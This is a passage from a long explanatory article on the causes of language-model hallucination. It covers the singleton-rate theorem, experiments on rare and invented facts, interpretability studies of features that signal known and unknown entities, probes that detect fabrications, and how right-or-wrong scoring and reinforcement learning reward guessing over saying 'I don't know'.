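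The last column comes from a second part of the theorem, in which Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model that does nearly as well as possible. It memorises every answer in the training text, outputs "I don't know" as often as the text does, and otherwise picks an answer at random. With plenty of data, its error rate is almost exactly the singleton rate, so the theorem could not be made much stronger.

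### How far the theorem reaches

Collecting more text may not lower the singleton rate much. In many kinds of data, a few items are very common and a great many are very rare. Kalai and Vempala note that in such data, a constant fraction of items often appears just once, however large the collection grows. Developers also remove duplicates from training text, which turns some repeated facts into singletons.

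The assumption of random answers is harder to defend. A surname may hint at a birthplace, and a person's age may hint at the year they earned a degree. Kalai and Vempala admit that models might hallucinate less about lunches if many people ate predictably. The bound is most convincing for facts like birthdays and much less convincing for facts that follow rules, such as sums, where errors are not statistically inevitable.

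In Kalai and Vempala's original theorem, the model produces statements without being asked questions, as a base model does with no prompt, and "I don't know" is not an option. *Innovation* (2026) points out a weakness in one of the theorem's several versions. That version's allowance for error grows with the size of the training set, so the bound guarantees nothing once the number of documents exceeds roughly the number of unseen statements for each true one. The weakness comes from that version's weaker assumptions, so it doesn't show that a large enough corpus would prevent hallucination. Another version, which also assumes that no unseen statement is much more probable than the rest, doesn't have this weakness, and neither does the 2025 theorem.

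*Innovation* also separates two claims. The first is that a calibrated model must sometimes hallucinate, which follows whenever the share of missing facts is larger than a small error term. The second is that it hallucinates at about the rate at which facts are missing. The rate matters far more to users, since a model that invented one birthday in a thousand would be much better than one that invented one in five.

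The theorem is least useful for explaining invented references, which are among the most notorious hallucinations. A published paper usually appears many times in training text, in other papers' bibliographies, on its authors' web pages and in indexes, so few papers should be singletons. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical reason for models to invent references, except perhaps to very recent work. That exception fits the GhostCite results, where nearly all the references dated 2025 were invented, but the theorem can't explain the invented references with older dates.

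A more likely cause is limited capacity. A model has to fit every kind of information in its training text into a fixed number of parameters. OLMo-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, learned from roughly 3 trillion tokens, so it can have stored only a small part of that text word for word. Kalai and colleagues treat such failures separately, under the heading of poor models. Their example is the trigram model, an older type that predicts each word from the previous two. It cannot reliably finish both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", because both end in the same two words. If the two sentences are equally common, it will get at least half of the endings wrong, however much text it learns from.

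### Rare facts and repeated facts in experiments

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) directly tested the relationship between singletons and errors. They took 20,000 true facts from the film database IMDb, each consisting of an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They repeated some facts more than others, drew 5,000 training examples from the result, and used them to train a bigram model, which predicts each item from the one before it. They counted a generated statement as a hallucination if it did not match one of the 20,000 facts.

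As the singleton rate went from 0 to 100 per cent, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50 per cent. A 50 per cent rate when every fact is a singleton is consistent with the theorem, because the theorem subtracts miscalibration from the singleton rate, and the models trained on more singletons were also worse calibrated. Some of the errors probably came from the bigram model's short context and not from missing facts, since Miao and Kearns found that models that used more of the preceding text generally hallucinated less.

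They then deliberately made the models miscalibrated by counting some training examples an extra time. The singleton rate in the original data stayed the same, but hallucination fell by up to 40 per cent. Miao and Kearns suggest that developers reconsider removing duplicates so thoroughly. It is doubtful how much this would help a chatbot, though. A model that generates text freely will make fewer errors if it mostly repeats the facts it has seen most often, but that doesn't help someone who asks for an obscure birthday.

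Zucchet and colleagues show the effect of frequency more plainly, using made-up people. In one experiment, 8,000 of 128,000 people were "celebrities", who appeared eight times as often as the others. By the end of training, the model gave the celebrities' attributes confidently and correctly, but it was right only about half the time for everyone else. Further training on the obscure people alone raised its accuracy on them to nearly 70 per cent.

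Studies of full-sized language models support the same conclusion. Miao and Kearns cite Kang and colleagues (2023), who found that hallucination rose almost linearly as questions became less like the training data. Teaching a model the missing facts later can make it lose facts it already learned. When Zucchet and colleagues trained a finished model on entirely new people, it lost much of its accuracy on the old ones within a few hundred steps, well before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies reduced the damage but did not prevent the initial drop in accuracy.

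### Does every model have to hallucinate?

The theorem does not show that hallucination is inevitable, though some researchers have concluded that it is. *Hallucination is Inevitable*, a 2024 paper by Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli, makes this claim in its title, and articles in the scientific press have made similar claims. Kalai and colleagues disagree. They describe a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It can give the chemical symbol for gold or add 3 and 8, and it says "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. Some questions, such as what a well-encrypted message says, are too hard for any computer to answer in a reasonable time, but "I don't know" is a valid answer to those too.

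The same reply works for language models, and the theorem itself shows how. Suppose that 20 per cent of questions concern birthdays missing from the training text, and that a model declines to answer all of them. Its error rate on them is zero. It is also miscalibrated by about 0.2, because it says "I don't know" far more often than the training text does, and this cancels the singleton rate in the bound. "Miscalibrated" sounds like a fault, but here it only means that the model no longer imitates how often people in the text gave an answer. Post-training can produce this kind of miscalibration. (Whether it does depends partly on how developers grade the answers, which a later section discusses.)

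The database program is a weak counterexample, however, because it is useless for most of what people ask. A more serious argument for inevitability is that a model can't be both wide-ranging and always right. This argument comes from a line of theory that Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan began in 2024. In their framework, a "language" is any set of valid strings. An algorithm sees more and more examples from an unknown language and has to produce new valid strings, making only a finite number of mistakes.

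Their main result, as *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) explains, is that an algorithm can succeed whenever the possible languages form a countable collection, meaning one that could be written as a list, even an endless one. After some point, such an algorithm never hallucinates again, but it may produce only a narrow part of the language. According to Kalai and colleagues, this work and a later paper by Alkis Kalavasis, Anay Mehrotra and Grigoris Velegkas (2025) show that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid strings or fail to cover the full range of valid ones.

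*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* considers an algorithm that may keep making mistakes forever, as long as they stay below a certain rate. Tolerating these errors makes it possible to generate some collections that are impossible to generate under the original rule. These collections are all uncountable, so the finding has little direct bearing on chatbots.

Invented facts seem better described as a trade-off between range and accuracy than as inevitable. This also matches the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B, which was cautious about nonexistent things but also reluctant to answer ordinary questions. But the trade-off concerns how much a model can say that is both valid and new. It doesn't require a model to supply a birthday when asked for one it has no information about.

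### Names that were never in the training text

The singleton theorem assumes that every question has a correct answer besides "I don't know", so it does not directly cover the conference Methods in Intelligent Human. Kalai and Vempala treat such cases as a separate cause of hallucination. Their example is the prompt "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", which has no true continuation. It could continue with "actually never mind, I have no idea", but people seldom write that way, so a model trained on their writing is unlikely to do so either.

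The particular fact a model invents may depend on fragments of the prompt. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* that models often respond to such fragments, which need not be adjacent, rather than to the whole prompt. Most long passages occur only once in the training text, so the model cannot learn a separate continuation for each and has to rely on shorter combinations of words from that text.

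In their main example, the prompt to OLMo-7B describes a successful singer who was born in New York and never watched *The Lion King*. It then continues "He is El", and the model completes the name as Elton John. Elvis Crespo would have fitted, because he was born in New York. Elton John wasn't born there, but he wrote songs for *The Lion King*, and mentioning the film made his name more probable even though the singer in the prompt never saw it.

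Sun and colleagues measure the strength of such a link by dividing how often an output appears when the fragment is in the prompt by how often it appears in general, then taking the logarithm. The result is positive if the fragment makes the output more likely. If the fragments act independently, their logarithms add up, and the model hallucinates when the total for a false answer exceeds the total for the true one. A strong link to a false answer produces a confident error, as with Elton John. If all the links are weak, as they are for rare facts, the choice between answers depends on chance.

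The fragments of a real prompt are unlikely to be independent, and Sun and colleagues present this part of their account as intuition rather than proof. But they report that their method for finding the responsible fragments, which tests each one in many different prompts, worked better than standard techniques. They also report that the links it found appeared in the training corpus.

This account fits invented names because testers build them from familiar parts. "Methods in" is linked to real conferences, which are linked to cities, and there is no true answer to outweigh these links. Something similar may explain why Gemma 3 12B placed the "Delta Air train crash" in a specific town in New York, though nobody seems to have traced the source of that answer.

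In Zucchet and colleagues' experiment, such links made the model overconfident about people it had never seen. The team tested it on 16,000 people who had not appeared in training. These people had been assigned attributes, but the model could not distinguish their names from names that belonged to nobody. The best response would have been to use the overall frequencies of birthplaces and employers, as the model had done during its plateau. Instead it favoured particular wrong answers, and its loss was higher than that of an ideal guesser who knows nothing about individuals.

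This overconfidence appeared shortly after the plateau, just as the model began to learn about individuals in its training population. It therefore seems to be a side effect of storing facts about individuals, perhaps because a new name resembles some stored names and triggers recall of their attributes. The theorem's calibrated guesser spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers, so overconfidence is an additional source of error. The biographies may have made it worse, since they gave all six attributes for every person and the model was never trained on a name about which nothing was known. Zucchet and colleagues call the test preliminary, and larger models trained on ordinary text may behave differently.

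The model was still less confident about the unseen people than about those it had learned about. Its top answer had a lower probability on average, and the remaining probability was more spread out. Zucchet and colleagues take this to mean that such hallucinations can be detected, at least to some extent, from the model's probabilities.

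## How does a model tell a name it knows from one it does not?

An unfamiliar name changes a model's internal activity before the model writes any answer. Researchers have found signals of this change in several models, and can alter them to make a model decline a question it would have answered, or answer one it would have declined. However, the signals track familiarity. They do not show whether the named thing exists, and they are a poor guide to whether the model has the particular fact a user wants.

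### How a model recalls a fact

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a vector called the hidden state, and each layer adds to that vector. Within a layer, small components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and blocks of neurons called MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) work on one token at a time. After the top layer, the model turns the last token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

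Suppose a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays. "Michael" and "Jordan" are both common names, so neither identifies him on its own. Early attention heads combine the two at the last token of the name, "Jordan". Early MLPs then add attributes associated with the full name, such as basketball and Chicago. Attention heads in later layers move the requested attribute from "Jordan" to the end of the prompt, which makes "basketball" the most likely answer.

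Kevin Meng, Mor Geva, Neel Nanda and others identified this sequence in earlier models. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a similar one in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They ran the model on a question about a known player and saved the hidden state from one position in one layer. Then they inserted it at the same position while the model processed a question about an unknown player. If the model became more likely to name the known player's team, the saved hidden state must have carried information about that team.

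Two heads were especially important in the smaller model, Gemma 2 2B. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one promoted "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams, and the other promoted "NBA" and "basketball". But the first head also promoted "Niagara" for Leonard and "Lancaster" for the German town of Detmold, so these heads seem to carry loose associations along with facts.

A model can also store a fact but fail to use it when answering. *Before the Word* (2026) describes an experiment by Biran and colleagues on two-step questions, in which the model must identify an unnamed thing before it can recall a fact about it. The model completed the first step in early layers but the second only in late ones. Copying a hidden state from a later layer back into an earlier one corrected the answers to up to 66 per cent of the questions the model had got wrong. Some of the semantic illusions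 that Kim and colleagues found by rephrasing questions may have a similar cause.

### Features and steering

Single neurons are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a second and simpler network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

hidden state ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b

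Each d is a fixed direction, each a measures how strongly that direction is present, and b is a constant. Training rewards an accurate sum but penalises every a that is not zero, so only a few directions are active at once. Many of them respond to one recognisable property of the text. Researchers call these directions features, and label them by reading the passages where they are active.

A feature that is active on unfamiliar names might accompany refusals without causing them. To test this, researchers steer the model, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the hidden state while the model runs. If the answers change as expected, the feature can affect behaviour. Any large change to the hidden state may disrupt a model, so researchers also add random directions for comparison.

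### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues took 34,734 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database. They asked Gemma 2 for facts about each one, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest.

All of these entities were real, so "unknown" meant only that the model had failed to recall the facts. Some of the labels must be wrong, as Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge, because a model can guess a song's genre correctly or know things about a city that it wasn't asked about.

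Ferrando and colleagues scored each feature by how much more often it was active on known entities than on unknown ones, or the reverse. A feature's overall score was its lowest score among the four types of entity, so a feature that worked only for films scored low. The most general features were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the best feature for known entities was active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". The best one for unknown entities was active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". They found similar features in Llama 3.1 8B.

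A word's improbability can explain little of what the features for unknown names do. The team compared each feature's activity on ordinary web text with the probability that the model had given to each token, and the correlations were all between 0.00 and 0.07.

Another test used 283 songs that came out after the models' training data ended. These are the percentages of titles on which each feature was active:

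| Model | Known-entity feature | Unknown-entity feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 6 | 53 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22 | 55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13 | 76 |

The difference is in the expected direction for all three models, but the features missed many titles. In Gemma 2 2B, neither feature was active on at least 41 per cent of the titles. Some new songs may share titles with older ones, and the models may not recognise a title made of everyday words as a name.

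### Changing the answer by changing the signal

Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown entities, some of which it already declined. When they raised the unknown-entity feature, the model declined almost every question, whatever the type of entity. Raising the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, and in Llama 3.1 8B not at all. Refusals fell much further when the team altered the model's weights so that no layer could write the unknown-entity direction into the hidden state. In these models, refusal seems to depend mainly on the unknown-entity signal.

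Raising the known-entity feature could still change individual answers. The chat model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent basketball player, but invented an answer after the team raised that feature.

Steering is imprecise, however. Leo Barnhorst was a real player about whom the model had no correct facts, and without steering it gave his birthplace as Berlin. A moderate push along the unknown-entity feature made it reply that it lacked such information. With some stronger pushes, it called him a professional soccer player, so strengthening the feature does not guarantee that the model will admit ignorance. The pushes in the main experiment were about twice as large as the hidden state itself, so they show what the feature can do but not how much it contributes to an ordinary refusal.

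The team had found these features in the base model, and they still controlled refusals in the chat version. Post-training therefore seems to have connected refusal to a signal that already existed. (The next section looks at how post-training rewards or discourages refusal.)

The features also affect recall. The two heads that carry attributes attend more to a known name than to an unknown one. Raising the unknown-entity feature on a known name reduced this attention, while raising the known-entity feature on an unknown name increased it. Recall may therefore be weaker for an unfamiliar name both because the early layers have few facts to add and because the later heads take less from the name. The attention result was weaker in Gemma 2 9B, where the top unknown-entity feature reduced attention significantly more than a random feature in only 1 of 10 comparisons, against 9 of 10 in the smaller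 Gemma and all 10 in Llama.

### A refusal that is on by default

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a network with 30 million features to stand in for the model's neurons. They could then graph which features strengthened or weakened others for a single prompt.

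When the prompt was "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", with no sign of a conversation, the model continued with "Pickleball". Nobody well known has that name, but a sport is the natural way to complete the sentence. When a user asked the same question in a chat, the model apologised and said it could find no definite record of him.

The graph for the chat contained a group of "can't answer" features. Features that respond to the chat format activated them, so the model seems to begin every conversation with a tendency to decline. A second group of features, for unfamiliar names, strengthened this tendency and also seemed to be on by default whenever a name appeared. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppressed both groups, and the model answered "Basketball". On this account, the model only has to recognise familiar names, not unfamiliar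 ones, because it declines by default.

Lindsey and colleagues tested this by changing the features' activity. When they raised the known-answer features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they lowered the same features for Jordan, it sometimes gave answers like "Hypothetical". But activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan, whereas raising the unknown-entity feature in Gemma 2 had made that model decline to answer about a well-known player. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity. The team concluded that it had found only part of the mechanism.

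The graphs are partial. They gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and the published examples come from the successes. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why a head attends more to one name than to another. In Gemma 2, this difference in attention was one of the main differences between known and unknown names.

The mechanism can fail when the name is familiar but the fact is missing. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Several known-entity and known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features. When the team suppressed these known-entity and known-answer features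 strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, when asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors. The model seems to have treated Karpathy's name as evidence that it could answer a question about his papers.

### Familiar names and real things

How familiar a name is to a model depends on the text the model learned from, so familiarity is not a reliable sign that the named thing exists. Sherlock Holmes is familiar but fictional, while Josh Batson is a real person whose name was unfamiliar to Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) also uses familiarity to divide nonexistent entities into those from well-known fiction, which probably appear in training text, and newly constructed ones, which should not.

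*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) shows that the difference can be large in Bielik, a family of Polish models. Brzezinka compared famous, obscure and invented Polish names, with 42 of each for athletes, cities, writers and musicians. The famous athletes included the footballer Robert Lewandowski, and the invented names were plausible ones in the style of "Roman Lewandowicz". Brzezinka measured how evenly activity was spread across a layer's neurons before the model began its answer.

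The table shows how well this measure separated the groups of athletes, given as AUROCs. An AUROC is the chance that a random member of the group meant to score higher does score above a random member of the other group. A value of 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column shows how many of the 42 famous athletes each model described correctly in all five attempts.

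| Bielik model | Famous vs invented | Famous vs obscure | Obscure vs invented | Athletes always described correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 4.5B | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 2 |
| 7B | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 10 |
| 11B | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 19 |

The measure separates famous athletes from obscure ones more easily than it separates obscure athletes from invented ones. This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if it tracked existence, since the famous and obscure athletes are all real. For the smallest model, the score of 0.70 for obscure against invented names is hardly evidence that the measure can separate them, because picking the best layer can give about 0.70 even with random labels. The larger models did somewhat better, perhaps because the invented names looked slightly odd or because the models were faintly familiar with the obscure ones.

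Familiarity did not guarantee correct facts either. The smallest model's activity separated the famous names almost perfectly, but the model described no athlete correctly in all five attempts. A common error was to identify an athlete correctly but add an invented achievement, such as a world championship that Lewandowski never won. The grading was harsh and could count an answer as wrong for being cut off. Under a more lenient rule, the four models got 6, 16, 24 and 33 athletes right, still a steep rise with size, while the familiarity signal hardly changed.

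Familiarity also comes in degrees. In a second study, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), Brzezinka used 1,200 real Polish entities, ranked by visits to their Wikipedia pages, and 240 invented ones. The study tested 12 models with probes, simple classifiers trained on the hidden state. In models with extra training on Polish text, more popular entities tended to get higher familiarity scores, with correlations averaging between 0.28 and 0.57. In the Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 models, the correlations were at most 0.11. These models separated real names from invented ones but barely distinguished popular entities from obscure ones. One Polish model had a correlation of 0.28, while the model it was built from had 0.10. How closely familiarity scores track popularity therefore seems to depend on the language and region that the training text covers.

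The language of the question mattered less. Brzezinka kept the Polish names but replaced "Kim jest" with "Who is", then tested probes trained on the Polish questions using names they had not seen in training. The probes kept at least 98 per cent of their performance on the Bielik models and 74 to 93 per cent on two Gemma 4 models. Since the names never changed, this does not show that a model would recognise a person whose name appears in another script or spelling.

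### Signs that an answer will be wrong

A model can be familiar with a name without knowing the requested fact, so some researchers have looked for a separate signal that an answer will be wrong. Ferrando and colleagues searched Gemma 2B, an earlier chat model, for features that differed between right and wrong answers, leaving out the questions it declined. The best feature had an AUROC of 73.2, where 100 is perfect. In ordinary web text, it responds to missing information, as in a report that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation". The feature therefore seems related to uncertainty, but if it were used to compare a correct answer with a wrong one, the correct answer would look more doubtful about a quarter of the time.

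It is harder to predict whether a model will make errors about a famous person than whether a name is unfamiliar to it. Brzezinka trained probes to separate famous athletes that a Bielik model described correctly from those it got wrong. The AUROCs ranged from 0.58 to 0.93, and some were no better than the results with shuffled labels. The higher figures are also uncertain because there were only 42 athletes.

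Even a successful probe may be detecting features of the question rather than anything the model has stored. A question about 2025, for example, is more likely to get a wrong answer, and a classifier can learn this from the wording alone. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, therefore compared each probe with classifiers that used only properties of the question, such as its wording, length, topic and year. For predicting correct answers from Qwen 3 1.7B, the probe's advantage was about 3 percentage points or less, which is within the noise. For Llama 3.2 3B, the advantage was 21 to 25 points on two standard quizzes, and about 81 per cent of it remained when Kazei trained the probe on one set of questions and tested it on another.

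Kazei notes that Meta trained its Llama 3 models to decline questions they tended to answer confidently and wrongly, while the published descriptions of Qwen 3 and Gemma include nothing similar. If that training explains the difference, developers may be able to strengthen a model's signal for missing facts. Three small models are too few to be sure, since they come from three companies and differ in many other ways.

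### Models that have the signal and still answer

An internal signal of unfamiliarity helps a reader only if it affects the answer, and in many models it does not. Brzezinka found two refusals and one hedged answer among 2,520 answers from the Bielik models about famous, obscure and invented athletes. In the second study, the largest Bielik, Qwen 3 and PLLuM models (PLLuM is another Polish family) each gave 1,600 answers and never declined. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), which measures how well models recognise names, found that some models declined more often as names became less recognisable, while others always produced a confident biography.

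Gemma 4 12B was the only model in Brzezinka's second study that refused. It refused 62 per cent of the time for invented entities and 44 per cent for real ones. Among the real entities, it refused more than half the time for athletes, writers and musicians, but only 3 per cent of the time for cities. A general tendency to refuse biographical requests seems to explain this better than a lack of knowledge does.

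Brzezinka also steered Gemma 4 towards treating names as familiar or unfamiliar. Steering towards unfamiliarity raised its refusal rate for famous athletes from 24 to 100 per cent. Steering towards familiarity cut its refusal rate for obscure and invented athletes from 73 per cent to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies instead. This reduction was much larger than the slight one Ferrando and colleagues got in Gemma 2. Brzezinka's direction ran from the average unfamiliar name to the average famous one, so steering towards familiarity may have removed signs of unfamiliarity as well as adding signs of familiarity. The experiment tested one model with 42 athletes in each group and used the same athletes to find the direction and to test it, so the effect may be smaller on new names.

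Kazei's results suggest that some refusals are prompted by the date in a question, not by an unfamiliar name or a gap in the model's knowledge. The test had 784 questions, including 153 about obscure facts from before the end of the training data. When asked who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars, Qwen 3 1.7B confidently named someone other than Rod Steiger, the actual winner. It got about two-thirds of the obscure questions wrong and never declined one. All 147 of its refusals were on questions about later events, nearly all of which mentioned a year.

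Kazei could also push Qwen's hidden state in a direction that made most of its wrong answers begin like refusals, but only about a third of these replies went on to decline. The rest went back to answering the question. Making the model start with the same words, without changing its hidden state, worked equally well. Pushing the opposite way turned most refusals into wrong answers but left the correct answers intact. The direction therefore seems to control how a reply begins and not whether the model can recall the fact. Kazei found no distinct feature for invention in Qwen, which fits the idea that the model makes up facts by the same process it uses to recall them.

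### Spotting invented entities as the model writes

Most of these experiments concern names that the user supplies, in models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, looked for names, dates and references that models invent in long answers, including answers from the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. Their probe, attached near the top of the model, estimates the probability that each token belongs to an invented entity. It runs while the model is writing and adds almost no computation.

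Claude Sonnet 4 used web search to label each entity in the training and test data as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. The team counted the last two as hallucinations, so a real but obscure person whom a search failed to find could count as an invention. A human checker agreed with 84 per cent of a sample of 50 labels. In another test, the labelling system caught 81 per cent of the errors the team had planted in Wikipedia passages, but it also flagged 16 per cent of the entities left unchanged.

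On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the simple probe had an AUROC of 0.87, and a version that also adjusted the model's weights reached 0.90. Semantic entropy, a standard method that generates several answers and measures how much their meanings vary, had an AUROC of 0.71. At a setting that wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the supported entities, the best probe caught 72 per cent of the hallucinated ones. If a long answer had 100 entities and 10 were invented, that setting would catch about 7 of the 10 and wrongly flag 9 of the 90 supported ones, so more than half of the warnings would be false.

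Probes trained on one model could also detect fabrications in text written by another model, usually with an AUROC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. The probes therefore can't depend entirely on internal signals found only in the model that wrote the text. Different models learn from much of the same text, so a name that one model invents is probably unfamiliar to the others too.

Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to stop an answer and replace it with "I don't know" whenever the score rose too high. On a set of hard factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B normally attempted about 80 per cent and got fewer than 30 per cent of those right. Stopping answers this way improved its accuracy on the questions it still answered, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. The team considers this loss too large for practical use.

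A probe for invented entities can also miss errors in which every name is real. For example, Claude attributed an ImageNet paper to Andrej Karpathy, who did not write it. Both Karpathy and the paper exist, so checking each name separately would not reveal the error.

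## Why do models answer when they could say they do not know?

Many of the models in the last section had an internal signal that a name was unfamiliar but answered anyway. Part of the reason is that developers usually test models, and often train them, with scoring that gives no credit for "I don't know". Another likely cause is that the example answers used in post-training often contain facts that the base model never learned.

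### Why guessing wins a test

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for any other response, including "I don't know." An answer with a probability p of being right earns p points on average, so any guess with some chance of being right is better than declining. A model that guesses a thousand unknown birthdays will get about three right and 997 wrong, which puts it about three points ahead of a model that declines them all. Kalai and colleagues prove that declining is never the best choice under any right-or-wrong grader, though they call the proof trivial.

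The scoring also favours specific answers over vague ones. Kalai's birthday is in autumn, but a grader looking for a date would give "sometime in autumn" no credit, while a guess of "30 September" might get a point.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular tests they examined score answers this way. These include SWE-bench, in which models fix software bugs, and GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. The exception is WildBench, where a language model rates each answer from 1 to 10. Even there, the guidelines suggest that "I don't know" may get a lower rating than a fair answer that contains made-up information.

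Most of the ten tests cover reasoning, mathematics or programming, not facts about obscure people. They can only encourage invented birthdays if a habit of always answering spreads from one kind of question to another. (Some evidence that it does comes from training on mathematics, discussed below.)

In a post published with the paper, Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last row of this table applies a penalty of one point for each wrong answer:

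| Per 100 questions | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| Declined | 52 | 1 |
| Score by accuracy alone | 22 | 24 |
| Score with one point off per error | −4 | −51 |

o4-mini leads by two points on accuracy alone but trails by 47 with the penalty. Any penalty above about 0.04 points per error would reverse the ranking, because o4-mini's two extra right answers came with 49 extra wrong ones.

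If a wrong answer is penalised as much as a right one is rewarded, o4-mini and GPT-5-thinking-mini both score below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question. GPT-5-thinking-mini is far more cautious than o4-mini, but it was right on only 46 per cent of the questions it answered, so it still answers too often for someone who thinks a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good.

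### A stated penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state how confident a model should be before it answers. If the confidence target is t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with a probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering. This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t, so answering pays only when the model is more confident than the target.

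The penalty is 1 point for a target of 0.5 and 9 points for a target of 0.9. For 0.75 the formula gives 3 points, although the paper's text gives 2, which seems to be a mistake (a penalty of 2 belongs to a target of two-thirds). If a model is 60 per cent sure of a birthday, answering would gain it 0.2 points on average with a target of 0.5, but lose it 0.6 with a target of 0.75, so in the second case it should decline.

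Several Indian entrance exams and AA-Omniscience already penalize wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. Kalai and colleagues also want the confidence target written into each question, because developers who don't know the penalty have to guess how cautious their model should be, and no single level of caution suits every test. They want the penalty added to the main tests that developers already compete on, including SWE-bench, because a few specialist hallucination tests can't outweigh hundreds that reward guessing.

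The proposal would also let testers check whether a model adjusts properly, by asking the same questions with different targets and seeing whether it declines more often as the target rises. To adjust properly, a model needs a usable estimate of its own chance of being right, and the internal signals described in the last section were often poor at predicting errors. Kalai and colleagues are more optimistic. They point out that knowing one's limits can be easier than knowing the answers. For example, a small model that has learned no Māori can decline every question in Māori, whereas one that has learned a little must work out which questions it can handle.

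The formula applies less well to invented names. No guess about which city hosted Methods in Intelligent Human can be right, so guessing earns nothing under either kind of scoring. But if every question a model has seen had an answer, it has no basis for treating a new one as unanswerable. To reward the correct response, a test would have to include unanswerable questions and give a point for rejecting them.

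### Do test scores affect training?

If laboratories do not train their models directly on these published tests, the scoring cannot itself teach a model to guess. OpenAI acknowledges in its post that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations", but argues that scoreboards based on accuracy motivate developers to build models that guess. That is plausible, but the influence can't be overwhelming, because OpenAI released GPT-5-thinking-mini even though it was slightly less accurate on SimpleQA than the older o4-mini.

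A better reply is that training itself often uses right-or-wrong scoring. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, the argument about test-takers applies directly to the model in training.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested how scoring affects whether a model guesses or declines to answer. They trained Llama 2 7B with reinforcement learning on trivia and multiple-choice questions, giving 2 points for a right answer and deducting 3 for a wrong one. In one version, declining also lost 3 points, so guessing could never score worse than declining. In the other, declining scored zero, so answering had a better expected score only if the chance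 of being right was above 60 per cent. As the test questions became less familiar, the first version guessed more often, while the second declined more often.

This shows that changing the score for declining can change whether a model invents an answer. But the evidence comes from only one small model from 2023, and it doesn't show what rewards commercial developers use.

### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

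Developers now use reinforcement learning heavily to make models better at mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how this training affects abstention. They trained four small models on about 40,000 competition problems, then gave them unanswerable questions, each with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know.

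In one problem, someone had erased a number from a row of consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard. The original problem said that the numbers began with 1. The altered version omitted this detail and so had no single solution, but a model trained in the usual way assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

Training on mathematics alone cut the refusal rate of Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on one set of unanswerable word problems from 30 to 8 per cent. After training, all four models declined less often on all three sets of questions, usually 2 per cent of the time or less. The effect extended beyond mathematics, since one set contained factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. However, none of the models had declined very often before training, so the ability they lost was modest.

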